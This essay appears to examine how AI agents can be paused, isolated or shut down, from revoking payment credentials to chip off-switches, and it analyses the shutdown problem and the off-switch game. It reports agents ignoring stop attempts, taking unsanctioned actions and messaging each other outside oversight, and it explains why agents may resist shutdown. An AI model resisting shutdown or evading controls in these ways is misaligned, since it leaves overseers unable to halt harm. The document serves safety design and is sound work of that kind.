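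Court review may not end a stop, even when the court blocks the order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", but the government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt, because the injunction covered only the original order. Meanwhile, rigs had left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

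Automatic expiry protects a company from an agency that has lost interest or never had a good reason for the stop, but it may also let a dangerous system resume because an official missed a deadline. The order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX avoided that risk by setting no end date. Expiry suits cases where a wrongful stop would do more damage than a premature restart. If a restart could kill people, an order that stays in force while a court reviews it is safer.

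## Pausing and isolating a running system

The clerk's button for stopping the invoice agent might send the model a message, halt the harness or revoke the agent's bank credential. Each option leaves different parts of the system running. The times below are typical of a well-built system with someone ready to act.

| Where the halt acts | What stops | What keeps running | How fast | Does it need the agent's cooperation? |
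|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | New requests, if the model complies | The tool call in progress; all other instances | When the model next receives input | Yes |
| Harness | That instance's model and tool calls | Programs the agent started separately; instructions already sent | Seconds | No, unless the agent can change the harness |
| Tool permissions | Chosen actions, such as payments | Reading, drafting and every other tool | At the next tool call | No, if a separate program checks them |
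| Credentials | Whatever needs that credential | The agent itself; instructions the service has accepted | Seconds, or until the credential expires | No, unless the agent holds or can create others |
| Network | Traffic across the blocked boundary | Work inside the boundary and at outside services | Seconds | No, unless the agent finds another route |
| Cloud account | The rented machines | Copies and services elsewhere | Seconds to minutes | No, unless the agent has administrator access |
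| Hardware | Everything on that machine | Copies on other machines | At once, if someone can reach it | No |

Sending the model a message is the weakest of these ways to pause an agent, even when the model would comply, because the model won't receive the message until the harness next calls it. If the agent has started a script that sends 200 payments, all 200 may go out before then.

A revoked credential can also keep working for longer than the operator expects. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it. If the forty instances together make 20 payments a minute and their tokens last fifteen minutes, up to 300 more payments could go out after the company revokes the tokens. Similarly, a new firewall rule may block new connections but leave open ones working. Cloud software often replaces machines that fail, so an operator who shuts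 down a server also has to turn off automatic replacement.

Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain the ability to halt an agentic system at every site where this is possible, though not to use every site each time. For the invoice agent, the best first step is to withdraw the bank's permission to make payments. That permission is close to the harm and out of the agent's reach, and withdrawing it leaves the rest of the agent's work intact.

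### A pause, step by step

Suppose the clerk pauses all forty instances at two o'clock on Monday. A separate control program carries out the pause in this order:

1. It blocks new actions. The harness takes no more invoices and refuses any payment that a model requests.
2. It settles or cancels what has already gone out, by asking the bank about every recent instruction and cancelling the payments scheduled for Friday.
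3. It saves the state, which includes the queue, the half-finished cases, the models' notes and the software versions.
4. It revokes the payment credential. The accountant keeps another that can only read the account.
5. It notifies people. The clerk gets confirmation that the pause has worked, and suppliers learn that their money will be late.
6. It holds, with timers and automatic restarts switched off, until an authorised person decides what happens next.

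Killing the harness would not recall Friday's payments, because the bank stores each instruction it accepts on its own computers and will carry it out whether or not the harness is still running. To stop a payment, the company has to ask the bank to cancel it before the bank's deadline.

Some payments will be in doubt because the harness stopped after sending the instruction but before receiving the reply. Engineers give each payment a unique reference and record it before sending the instruction, so the control program can query the bank to check whether it received that reference. If the harness sends the same instruction again, a bank that checks references will reject the second copy. Without references, someone has to compare amounts and dates by hand, and two genuine orders for the same amount will look like a duplicate.

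The outside party may offer no way to cancel. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, describes an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system was supposed to allow. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Halting it afterwards would not have put the customer back on the list.

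In the sequence above, the payment credential stays active while the control program contacts the bank. If a fraudster has taken over the agent, even a few minutes may be too long. The company can remove this delay by giving the harness a credential that creates payments and the control program a separate one that can only cancel them. It can then revoke the harness's credential at once and still cancel Friday's payments.

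The saved state starts to go out of date as soon as the pause begins. Say the agent is paused on Monday with 60 invoices in its queue, and by Thursday the staff have paid 12 urgent ones by hand. If the agent resumes from the saved queue, it will pay those 12 again. A supplier may also have changed banks, or a manager may have withdrawn an approval. Before resuming, the harness should check every saved case against the current ledger and bank statement, and ask again for any approval that matters.

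The agent's notes can also preserve a fault. If text in a forged invoice caused it, that text may still be in the notes when the agent resumes. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers validate new information before an agent writes it to long-term memory, which would make a saved state safer to reuse. When nobody knows what the notes contain, it is better to discard them and have the agent read the remaining 48 invoices afresh.

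### Isolating one agent among many

Pausing an agent can hide what was going wrong, because investigators can no longer see what it would try next. Isolating the agent lets them keep watching while preventing it from moving money, but it can still damage anything inside the boundary and may look for a way out.

Investigators can also combine isolation with a halt, as happened at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a test of hacking ability. The institute had run the same challenge 122 times with several models. It found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet, across 10 of those runs.

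According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the affected environments. Later that day it disabled access to the tested models for all users. It had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off some of the models' safeguards, so the tests began without the boundary it needed in the emergency.

AISI says it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovery. This is encouraging evidence from a real emergency, but it is the institute's own account, and the hour excludes the time the agents were active before anyone noticed. Cutting off every user was a broad response to misconduct in 10 of 122 runs, but it was reasonable while staff were still working out which runs were affected.

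To quarantine a single agent, the operator has to cut its links to other agents as well as its links to the outside world. Suppose instance 17 of the invoice agent has copied a fraudster's account number into the shared supplier ledger. Withdrawing its credential stops instance 17, and the other thirty-nine go on paying the fraudster. A proper quarantine would cover:

- shared files, message queues and memory, including everything the agent has written there since it was last known to be sound;
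- credentials that it shares with other agents;
- any further agents or scheduled jobs that it has started;
- informal channels, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026.

When one of a company's forty instances appears faulty, the company should often pause the other thirty-nine too. Suppose pausing an instance costs 10 euros, and a faulty instance would do 500 euros of damage before anyone finds the cause. Pausing the others is worthwhile if the chance that they share the fault is above about 2%. Since they all run the same model and harness, the chance will usually be well above that. Quarantining only one instance makes sense when the fault clearly came from something only that instance received.

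Cloud providers can make quarantine easier by separating agents from the start. Bengio and colleagues recommend giving each session an isolated environment with its own state, memory and resources, which are cleared when the session ends. Tencent Cloud's *Agent Runtime* does this with a dedicated virtual machine per session. Clearing them protects the next session from contamination but would also erase the evidence and the saved queue, so an operator who wants to pause an agent should freeze its machine or copy the contents before ending the session.

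### The British government's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the agency is working with partners on formal guidance to replace it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports the NCSC's advice that organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately and, where necessary, restrict the agent's network access and its communications with the computers that run the model. The NCSC also recommends keeping those computers separate from the ones that execute the agent's actions. The operator can then cut the connection between them. If the harness, the model and the ledger all share one machine, shutting it down makes all three unavailable.

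The agency counts every key, access grant and logged-in session that an agent holds as part of the agent's "blast radius", meaning everything a fault or an attack could reach. Operators can also use an inventory of these as the list of what to revoke in an emergency. Logged-in sessions are easy to forget, since changing a password does not always end sessions opened with the old one.

The advice deals with isolation mainly through the sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out its four levels of network access:

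1. The agent has unrestricted internet access.
2. The agent can reach only approved destinations.
3. The agent can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. The agent has no external access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

The invoice agent needs level 2 to do its job, because it has to reach the bank and the mail server. Moving it to level 3 isolates it. It can still read saved invoices and draft payments, but it can't send them. If the model runs on another firm's computers, cutting the connection to it as well amounts to a pause, because the harness no longer receives any requests to carry out.

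Heaton, a technology consultant, points out that even an agent with read-only access can leak data. An attacker can plant instructions in a document that tell the agent to put private information into the next web address it visits. Heaton's solution is a list of approved destinations, which blocks most such leaks. However, the invoice agent's mail server is on the list and will deliver a message to anyone, so the company also has to restrict whom the agent can email.

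Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* also recommends that when an agent contacts other organisations' systems, it should be as easy as possible for them to see whose agent it is. A supplier whose website is flooded with requests could then phone the right company and ask it to shut the agent down. This would have helped less in the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents used other people's credentials.

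Infosecurity Magazine says the NCSC recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk deployments, while Professional Security and Heaton say it recommends them for every agent. The stricter reading is sensible for any agent that can spend money. The NCSC warns that an agent may find weaknesses in its own sandbox, so the company should keep the payment limit at the bank as well.

### Interruptibility and the ladder of responses

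The Singapore Consensus treats halting an agent as one part of interruptibility, which Bengio and colleagues define as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. Developers should build those mechanisms outside the model's reasoning, and deployers should decide how serious an anomaly must be to trigger each one. Whoever controls the agent's environment has to halt the agent and, where necessary, reverse its effects.

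The principle calls for graduated responses, from throttling and pausing to isolation and termination. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which Bengio and colleagues cite, has a "containment ladder" that first limits how often an agent may use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases activates a kill switch from which the agent can't recover.

Throttling is useful because it gives people time to think. In its May 2026 guidance, the NCSC noted that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. If the company slows its forty instances from 20 payments a minute to one, 15 payments will go out instead of 300 while a clerk spends fifteen minutes investigating an alert. Throttling on a false alarm does almost no harm, since most suppliers won't notice a payment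 that arrives an hour late.

Operators need not work through these measures in order. Trying throttling first while an attacker is emptying an account wastes time needed to stop the theft. The order is also only a rough guide to severity, because an isolated agent can keep corrupting the company's ledger, which a pause would prevent.

The requirement that people can stop an agent "at any point" is hard to meet literally, because an operation may be dangerous to leave half done. Designers usually keep operations small, so that the next safe stopping point is always close. Google Cloud has suggested "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions into chunks that operators can reverse as a unit. This works well for changes to a company's own ledger, but after a payment, the company has to ask the recipient to return the money.

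### What companies claim and what anyone has tested

Bengio and colleagues find that developers increasingly forbid agents to interfere with their own shutdown. Huawei's rules for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system, for example, bar them from disabling the back key or the functions that end a process. In a case study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, Singapore's regulator recommends running kill switches on a control layer separate from the agent. The Consensus gives no test results showing that these controls work.

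OpenAI says it needs 35 seconds to halt a model's output in research work, but its responders have up to 30 minutes to rule out a serious alert, so a faster way to halt output would save little time.

OpenAI's automatic stop, triggered by internet access during training, avoids the wait for a human decision, but only in that case. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own. The outside testers who found vulnerabilities at OpenAI in the autumn were attacking its monitoring system, which has to work before anyone gives the instruction to stop.

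A company that wants to test whether it can halt a system should measure the time from the command to the system's last effect in the outside world. For the invoice agent, that effect is the last payment to reach the bank, which may come well after the harness shows the agent as stopped. The company should also run many drills. Twenty successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 in a row. Few finance departments will interrupt payments 300 times, so most drills have to run automatically on a copy of the system connected to a fake bank.

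### Steering an agent instead of halting it

Many faults are too minor to justify a halt. If the invoice agent starts treating credit notes as bills, the clerk could tell it to stop doing that and let it carry on. The Singapore Consensus asks developers to make such redirection possible without ending the workflow, and cites Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, whose users can change its approach while it works. A reviewer can also edit the action itself. LangChain, which supplies software for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, reject or alter each tool call, so the clerk could correct an amount before the payment goes out.

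The main argument for steering is that people will use it. Someone who knows that a halt will lose an afternoon's work may tolerate odd behaviour for too long, and a quick correction removes that reason to wait. Anthropic's research on how people use its agents, which the Consensus also cites, suggests that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often. This fits the argument, though it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

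But steering by message acts on the model's instructions, the only site in the table that depends on the agent's cooperation. The clerk also has to know what is wrong to steer the agent, whereas she can pause one that merely looks suspicious. And if a fraudster's invoice has planted instructions in the agent's notes, the agent may follow those instead of her correction.

A rough calculation shows how far the company should rely on it. Suppose a pause costs 10 euros and a correction costs 2, but corrections fail one time in twenty and the fault then does its damage. Steering is cheaper only if:

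0.05 × damage < 10 − 2

So it suits faults that could do less than 160 euros of damage, such as a credit note for 90 euros, but not a changed bank account.

The company can extend that range by withdrawing the agent's permission to make payments while the clerk corrects it. The agent then drafts its next few payments, the clerk checks them, and the bank restores the permission if they are right. This way, a failed correction results only in a bad draft. If the agent repeats the mistake, the clerk should pause it instead of correcting it again, because another message probably won't fix the cause.

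## Shutting a system down completely

If a fraudster has taken control of the invoice agent, or the agent repeats its mistake after every correction, the company will want to shut it down rather than pause it. Which parts have to stop depends on how much people are trying to shut down.

| Target | What must cease | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its harness, its queued actions, its access and anything else it has started | Instructions that outside services have already accepted |
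| One company's service | All use of the model through that company | Customers' harnesses, which can call another model |
| Every copy of a model | All running copies, and everyone's ability to start another | Copies that other people hold |
| All systems of a kind | Every developer's systems of that kind, and the training of new ones | Chips, know-how and developers who refuse to take part |

### From one agent to every copy of a model

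An AI agent began deleting the entire inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* reports that the agent continued despite her many attempts to stop it, until she ran to her desktop computer and shut it down there. One machine was enough in this case, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that isolating a single computer may not contain an agent with access to many connected services.

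Shutting down a company's whole service can be physically simple. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, told USA Today that cutting off a building or data centre could be "trivially easy". He was less sure that the company would do it, because a shutdown would also stop every other customer's work there and expose the company to claims. Suppose the shutdown would cost the company 5 million euros, and a rogue agent is about to do 50 million euros of damage to strangers. If the company isn't liable for that damage, it saves 5 million euros by leaving the agent running.

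Even if a developer withdraws its model, its customers' agents may keep running on another. The invoice agent's instructions, notes and bank credential stay with the harness, which sends the new model what it needs to continue the work. Nguyen, the law professor who compared models to actors, described switching from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's, then to other American models, and finally to a Chinese one.

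Businesses have a good reason to arrange such replacements in advance, since a model can suddenly become unavailable. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* quotes a security executive who advises them not to depend on a single provider for this reason. But a harness that switches models automatically will also switch when the developer has cut it off for doing harm. A company could let its harness switch automatically during ordinary outages but require a person's approval after a safety withdrawal. This rule would work only if developers told companies which interruptions were safety withdrawals, and criminals would ignore it.

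Shutting down every copy of a model is harder still. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model without contacting the developer. Once the developer has published the weights or a thief has copied them, the developer can't shut down those copies remotely, and deleting the original doesn't affect them.

The developer can still take down its own hosted version and download page, and stop providing updates and technical support. It can also ask file-hosting sites and cloud companies to remove the model. Most law-abiding companies would probably stop using it, but a criminal who already has a copy can keep using it without any of these services.

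In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a list of research questions, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how far AI could spread before an off-switch became infeasible. Their example is a model whose publication would make an off-switch infeasible. The last chance to stop every copy of such a model is before it is published. For a weaker model, the benefits of publication may justify the loss of control. For instance, a hospital with its own copy can keep using it after the developer withdraws the service.

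### Switches in the chips

People who hold a copy of a large model still need powerful chips to run it, so some researchers want to shut systems down by controlling the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such controls, starts with suspending a customer's account, which cloud providers can already do. But the customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and suspension doesn't affect anyone who owns the machines. The survey describes switches built into chips as largely theoretical.

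It credits the most detailed design to Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data. Petrie makes every block a dead man's switch, which halts its part of the chip unless someone keeps renewing permission. He does so because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. A block works like this:

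1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the operation it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old one.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, raises the allowance.
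5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block halts the operation again.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a chip with 80 billion.

The number of blocks is the main defence. Suppose an attacker with precise tools can bypass a block without damaging the chip 99% of the time. If he has to bypass 1,000 of them, he will succeed on about one chip in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). But this assumes that the attempts are independent, and a flaw in the shared design might let him bypass every block at once. Petrie therefore suggests combining several designs on each chip, including some that don't rely on cryptography.

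The switch would be too slow for many emergencies. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't interrupt legitimate users, but a dangerous system could run for days after the authoriser decided to stop it. Refusing a licence also halts everything on the chip. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or tasks to future work.

Everyone who relies on such chips has to trust whoever holds the secret key. Petrie doesn't settle who that should be, but mentions national regulators and the parties to an international agreement. They also have to trust the designers and manufacturers not to add a hidden way around the blocks. Petrie would check for this by taking apart a sample of finished chips. Data-centre owners who keep their machines offline to protect secrets may object to sending out about 10 kilobytes of data to request a licence.

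A thief with the key could issue unlimited licences, while someone who destroyed every copy of it would permanently disable the chips. Petrie's remedies include keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key. Requiring two people to agree makes a needed stop less likely for the invoice agent, but shared control of a dead man's switch makes a shutdown more likely, because the parties must agree to keep the chips running. If every signature is necessary, any one party can shut down all the chips by withholding its own, and a government could use that power against a rival's economy. Barnett and Scher also ask how to protect an off-switch from hackers and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down other systems.

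Chips take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the ones already in use takes longer. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, the older chips would still provide an eighth of the total after two and a half years. Their share would keep falling, but they could still run any model they can run today.

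### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways the US government might respond, alone and at short notice, if an uncontrolled AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity with imminent catastrophe.

| Option | How it would work | Why it might fail | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground | Buildings shield the computers inside them | Damage to power grids and communications; risk of nuclear retaliation |
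| Internet shutdown | Officials disrupt the routing of traffic, the address directory or the physical connections | The internet has many alternative routes | Disruption of finance, public safety, industry and the military |
| AI tools | One kind uses up the rogue AI's computing resources; another hunts it down and erases it | The rogue AI may outcompete them | People may lose control of the tools as well |

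The pulse is strong enough only over a fairly small area beneath each explosion. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Even then, a metal building without windows would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. If the AI recovered from backups, people would have to fight it without the computers and power supplies that the explosions had destroyed.

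Even shutting down the whole internet would not guarantee a stop, although Nguyen remarked that it was the only thing that would. The internet's address directory depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American. Disabling all 13 would stop most lookups after about a day, but software can also reach other machines by their numerical addresses. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchanges, as well as satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

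Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work, though he calls them highly speculative. Their designers would face a dilemma about stop conditions. The rogue AI could exploit any kill switch, but restrictions that kept a hunting tool under control might make it too weak to win. The tool's operators could give it whole data centres, though, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power.

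Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most, and that governments should plan their response together before one begins. His analysis doesn't show that every large shutdown would fail, because he leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. With advance planning, many countries could take such measures at once, and with much less damage. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) likewise recommends that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. Responders would also need to know whose system to stop. Working out who was responsible was a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue agents.

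### When other people depend on the system

A much smaller shutdown can also do harm. The Indian Express (2026) warns that abruptly stopping AI systems could disrupt power grids and financial services, and might allow cyberattacks. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a kill switch could also deprive people of AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. How much harm a shutdown does depends largely on what people can do without the system.

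Suppose a hospital takes 600 scans a day, 200 of them urgent. Its radiologists can read all 600 with an AI system's help and 400 without it. If the AI is off for five days, 1,000 scans will be waiting at the end, but the hospital can stop it safely because the radiologists can still read every urgent scan on time by taking those first. Now suppose a second hospital takes the same number of scans but has cut its staff so far that they can read only 150 a day unaided. After five days, 250 urgent scans will be waiting even if the radiologists read those first, so this hospital can't safely stop the AI, even if the AI is equally reliable there.

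A hospital that uses AI to read scans should keep enough trained staff to do the urgent work without it. The AI system also needs to shut down in sequence, as a chemical plant does, finishing the scan in progress and giving staff a list of the unread ones before it stops. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends an "AI mode switcher", which lets an operator turn off the AI component and leave the rest of the system working. The catalogue pairs this with a fallback that can return the system to its state before an AI decision.

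Fallbacks should not rely on AI. A second model will keep a hospital running if the first supplier has an outage, but it may have the same fault as the first, or the same shutdown order may cover both. Perez's proposals for what to do when a stop fails include fallbacks that work without AI.

A good fallback also makes people more willing to stop a system. If stopping would prevent 1 million euros of harm when an alarm is real and cost 100,000 euros when it is false, stopping is worthwhile when the alarm has more than about a 9% chance of being real. A fallback that cuts the cost of a false stop to 10,000 euros lowers that threshold to about 1%.

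Staff lose skills they don't use, so the hospital should regularly work for a day without the AI. If staff can't get through the urgent scans that day, the hospital should reduce its reliance on the system before an emergency forces it to. The objection is strongest for tasks that may have no adequate fallback, but the lack of a fallback is also a reason not to give those tasks to a system that people may need to stop.

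### The stand-down drill

Few organisations seem to have tested whether they can shut an agent down. ITPro reports that in a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted.

A stand-down drill checks whether an agent can still reach any system, or is still doing anything, after the order to stop. Homeland Security News Wire argues that organisations should give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will obey such an order. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, sets out a drill for internet providers, which would work for the invoice agent as follows:

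1. Staff give the agent several harmless jobs on a copy of the system. These include a payment scheduled at a fake bank, an email waiting to go out and a task that the agent has delegated to a second agent.
2. Halfway through, an authorised employee withdraws the agent's permission.
3. Someone else checks the results in the bank's and mail server's own records, since a green light on the agent's dashboard proves little.
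4. The checks continue until after the scheduled payment was due, because a queued action may run hours after the agent appears to have stopped.

| What staff check | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Queued payments and messages | None goes out after the deadline for stopping |
| Credentials | Every one fails when staff try to use it |
| Delegated tasks and other agents | All have ended, and none restarts |
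| Logs | The agent's log matches the outside records |
| Essential work | Staff can pay urgent suppliers without the agent |

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (Eurasia Review) proposes the last check, a similar standard for military systems. In its hypothetical example, an operator suspends an AI system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. A drill that relied on the interface would record the suspension as a success.

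The company should test shutdown on all forty agents while they are working together, as well as on each one alone. The arithmetic that protects Petrie's chip makes a full shutdown less reliable here, because if each agent stops 99% of the time, independently of the others, all forty will stop only about 67% of the time. Agents can also restart one another or take over unfinished work, so another drill should stop half of them and check whether the rest pick up the cancelled payments. Staff should also look for unofficial channels between the agents.

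On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that these include running drills, having ways to terminate agents quickly, and expecting agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should use AI systems to attack these controls only where an action that went beyond the test couldn't harm critical systems.

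### Halting, retiring and deleting a model

Halting a model ends its running copies but leaves its weights ready for use. Retiring a model ends its regular service, but the developer usually keeps the weights. Deleting a model permanently destroys every copy of its weights.

Anthropic halted public access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after the US government's order, and restored it worldwide on 1 July. It had retired an older model, Claude Opus 3, that January, but according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use it, so retirement doesn't always involve a shutdown. OpenAI went further by deactivating and encrypting the research model behind most of the July attack. Destroying every copy of the decryption key would have the same effect as deleting the model.

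Deleting a dangerous model's weights is the surest way to prevent it from being stolen or restarted, but it also destroys evidence. The October practices recommend preserving weights as far as an investigation needs them, so a developer should normally encrypt the weights first and consider deleting them only after investigators have finished.

### Whether shutdown could wrong the system

If an AI system has experiences or preferences that matter morally, shutting it down might wrong it, much as killing an animal might wrong the animal. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists this as the most speculative of the possible downsides of retiring models. The company says it remains uncertain about the moral status of its models.

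This objection is strongest against deletion. If people keep the weights and later conclude that the model has moral standing, they can run it again, but they could not undo a deletion. Storing weights costs little compared with running a model for the public, so even a small chance that the model has moral standing may justify keeping them.

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but doesn't promise to act on them. Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its retirement were generally neutral. Claude Opus 3 expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company concedes that the context of an interview can bias the answers. Training also shapes a model's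 statements about itself, so the interviews are weak evidence of whether it has interests. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Mowshowitz writes that the promises go beyond anything he has seen at other AI labs, but he also wants some access to older models to continue.

Preserving the weights doesn't fully answer the objection. Weights don't include a particular agent's notes and conversations, which a pause does save. If those matter morally, someone has to save them as well. A system with an interest in continuing to run might also lose something while it is off. Anthropic's promise could lapse if the company failed, unless someone else took over the files.

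None of this should make the clerk hesitate to halt an agent that is sending money to a fraudster. The loss to the suppliers is certain, while any wrong to the agent is speculative and probably small if the company keeps the agent's state and weights. Deleting a model requires more justification, because it couldn't be restored if people later discovered that it had moral standing.

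## Whether the system itself will accept a stop

People don't usually need a program's cooperation to stop it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind, which has no information about the people who could switch it off and no way to stop them. The invoice agent is different because it reads the company's email and acts on the company's computers. A more capable version might learn of a planned shutdown and act to avoid it.

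Researchers describe such agents as having goals and preferences, but they mean only that the agents behave as if they had them. An agent "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses actions that lead to it. The researchers' arguments don't depend on whether the agent feels anything.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Suppose the invoice agent's only goal is to pay as many invoices as possible. It has 100 in its queue and estimates a 10% chance that someone will shut it down before it starts. If it does nothing about this, it will pay 90 invoices on average. If it spends the time it would take to pay two invoices on preventing the shutdown, it will pay 98. The agent would therefore prevent the shutdown, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

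Self-preservation is an instrumental goal here, a means to something else. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that robots with very different objectives would share this instrumental goal. Stuart Russell, a co-author of that paper, made the point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes a passage in which Russell extends the point to "more or less" any definite objective.

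The argument has limits. If preventing the shutdown took as long as paying fifteen invoices, the agent would pay only 85, so it would do better to leave the switch alone. An agent that only has to pay today's invoices also gains little from running tomorrow. But it may never be completely sure that every payment arrived, and Goldstein and Robinson point out in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* that such an agent always has a reason to keep checking.

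Agents may also have several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that even if staying on helps with one goal, it may not help with all of them together. If the invoice agent also aims to respect the clerk's wishes, shutting down at her request serves that aim even though it leaves invoices unpaid. So the argument gives designers a reason to expect some pressure towards staying on, but how strong it is depends on the agent's other goals and what it would lose by resisting.

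### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether a machine could have a reason of its own to leave its off-switch working. Their model is a game between a person and a machine. The machine tries to do what is good for the person but doesn't know how good its next action would be. Call that value *U*. The person knows *U*, and the machine moves first. It has three choices:

1. It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene. The result is worth *U*.
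2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the machine off.

A rational person allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the machine off if *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth *U* or 0, whichever is larger, which mathematicians write as max(*U*, 0). Since the machine doesn't know *U*, it has to compare averages over the values it considers possible, written E:

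- Deciding alone: max(E[*U*], 0)
- Deferring to the person: E[max(*U*, 0)]

For any value of *U*, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the invoice agent is about to pay a batch of invoices. Paying is worth +1 if the invoices are genuine and −2 if they are forged, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance they are genuine.

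- Paying without asking: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to the clerk: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The clerk's decision adds 0.6 because she stops the forged batches, which would otherwise subtract 0.3 × 2. The machine keeps the switch because it gains from what she knows. It would have no such reason to keep a switch that went off at random, since a random shutdown carries no information about *U*.

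### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the clerk makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the batch is genuine or forged. Deferring is then worth:

0.7 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 2 × *e* = 0.7 − 1.3*e*

Deferring is better than the 0.1 from paying without asking only if *e* is below about 46%, which most clerks would manage. But if the agent is 95% sure that the batch is genuine, paying without asking is worth 0.85 and deferring is worth 0.95 − 1.05*e*, so the limit falls to about 10%. At 99% it is about 2%. The more confident the agent is, rightly or wrongly, the more reliable its supervisor must be for the agent to have a reason to defer.

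A clerk who lets some forged batches through but never stops a genuine one can't make the agent worse off than it would be without her. When the agent expects its action to be good, only false stops can give it a reason to bypass her. A company whose staff often stop the agent needlessly would therefore weaken its incentive to defer to them, which the game relies on.

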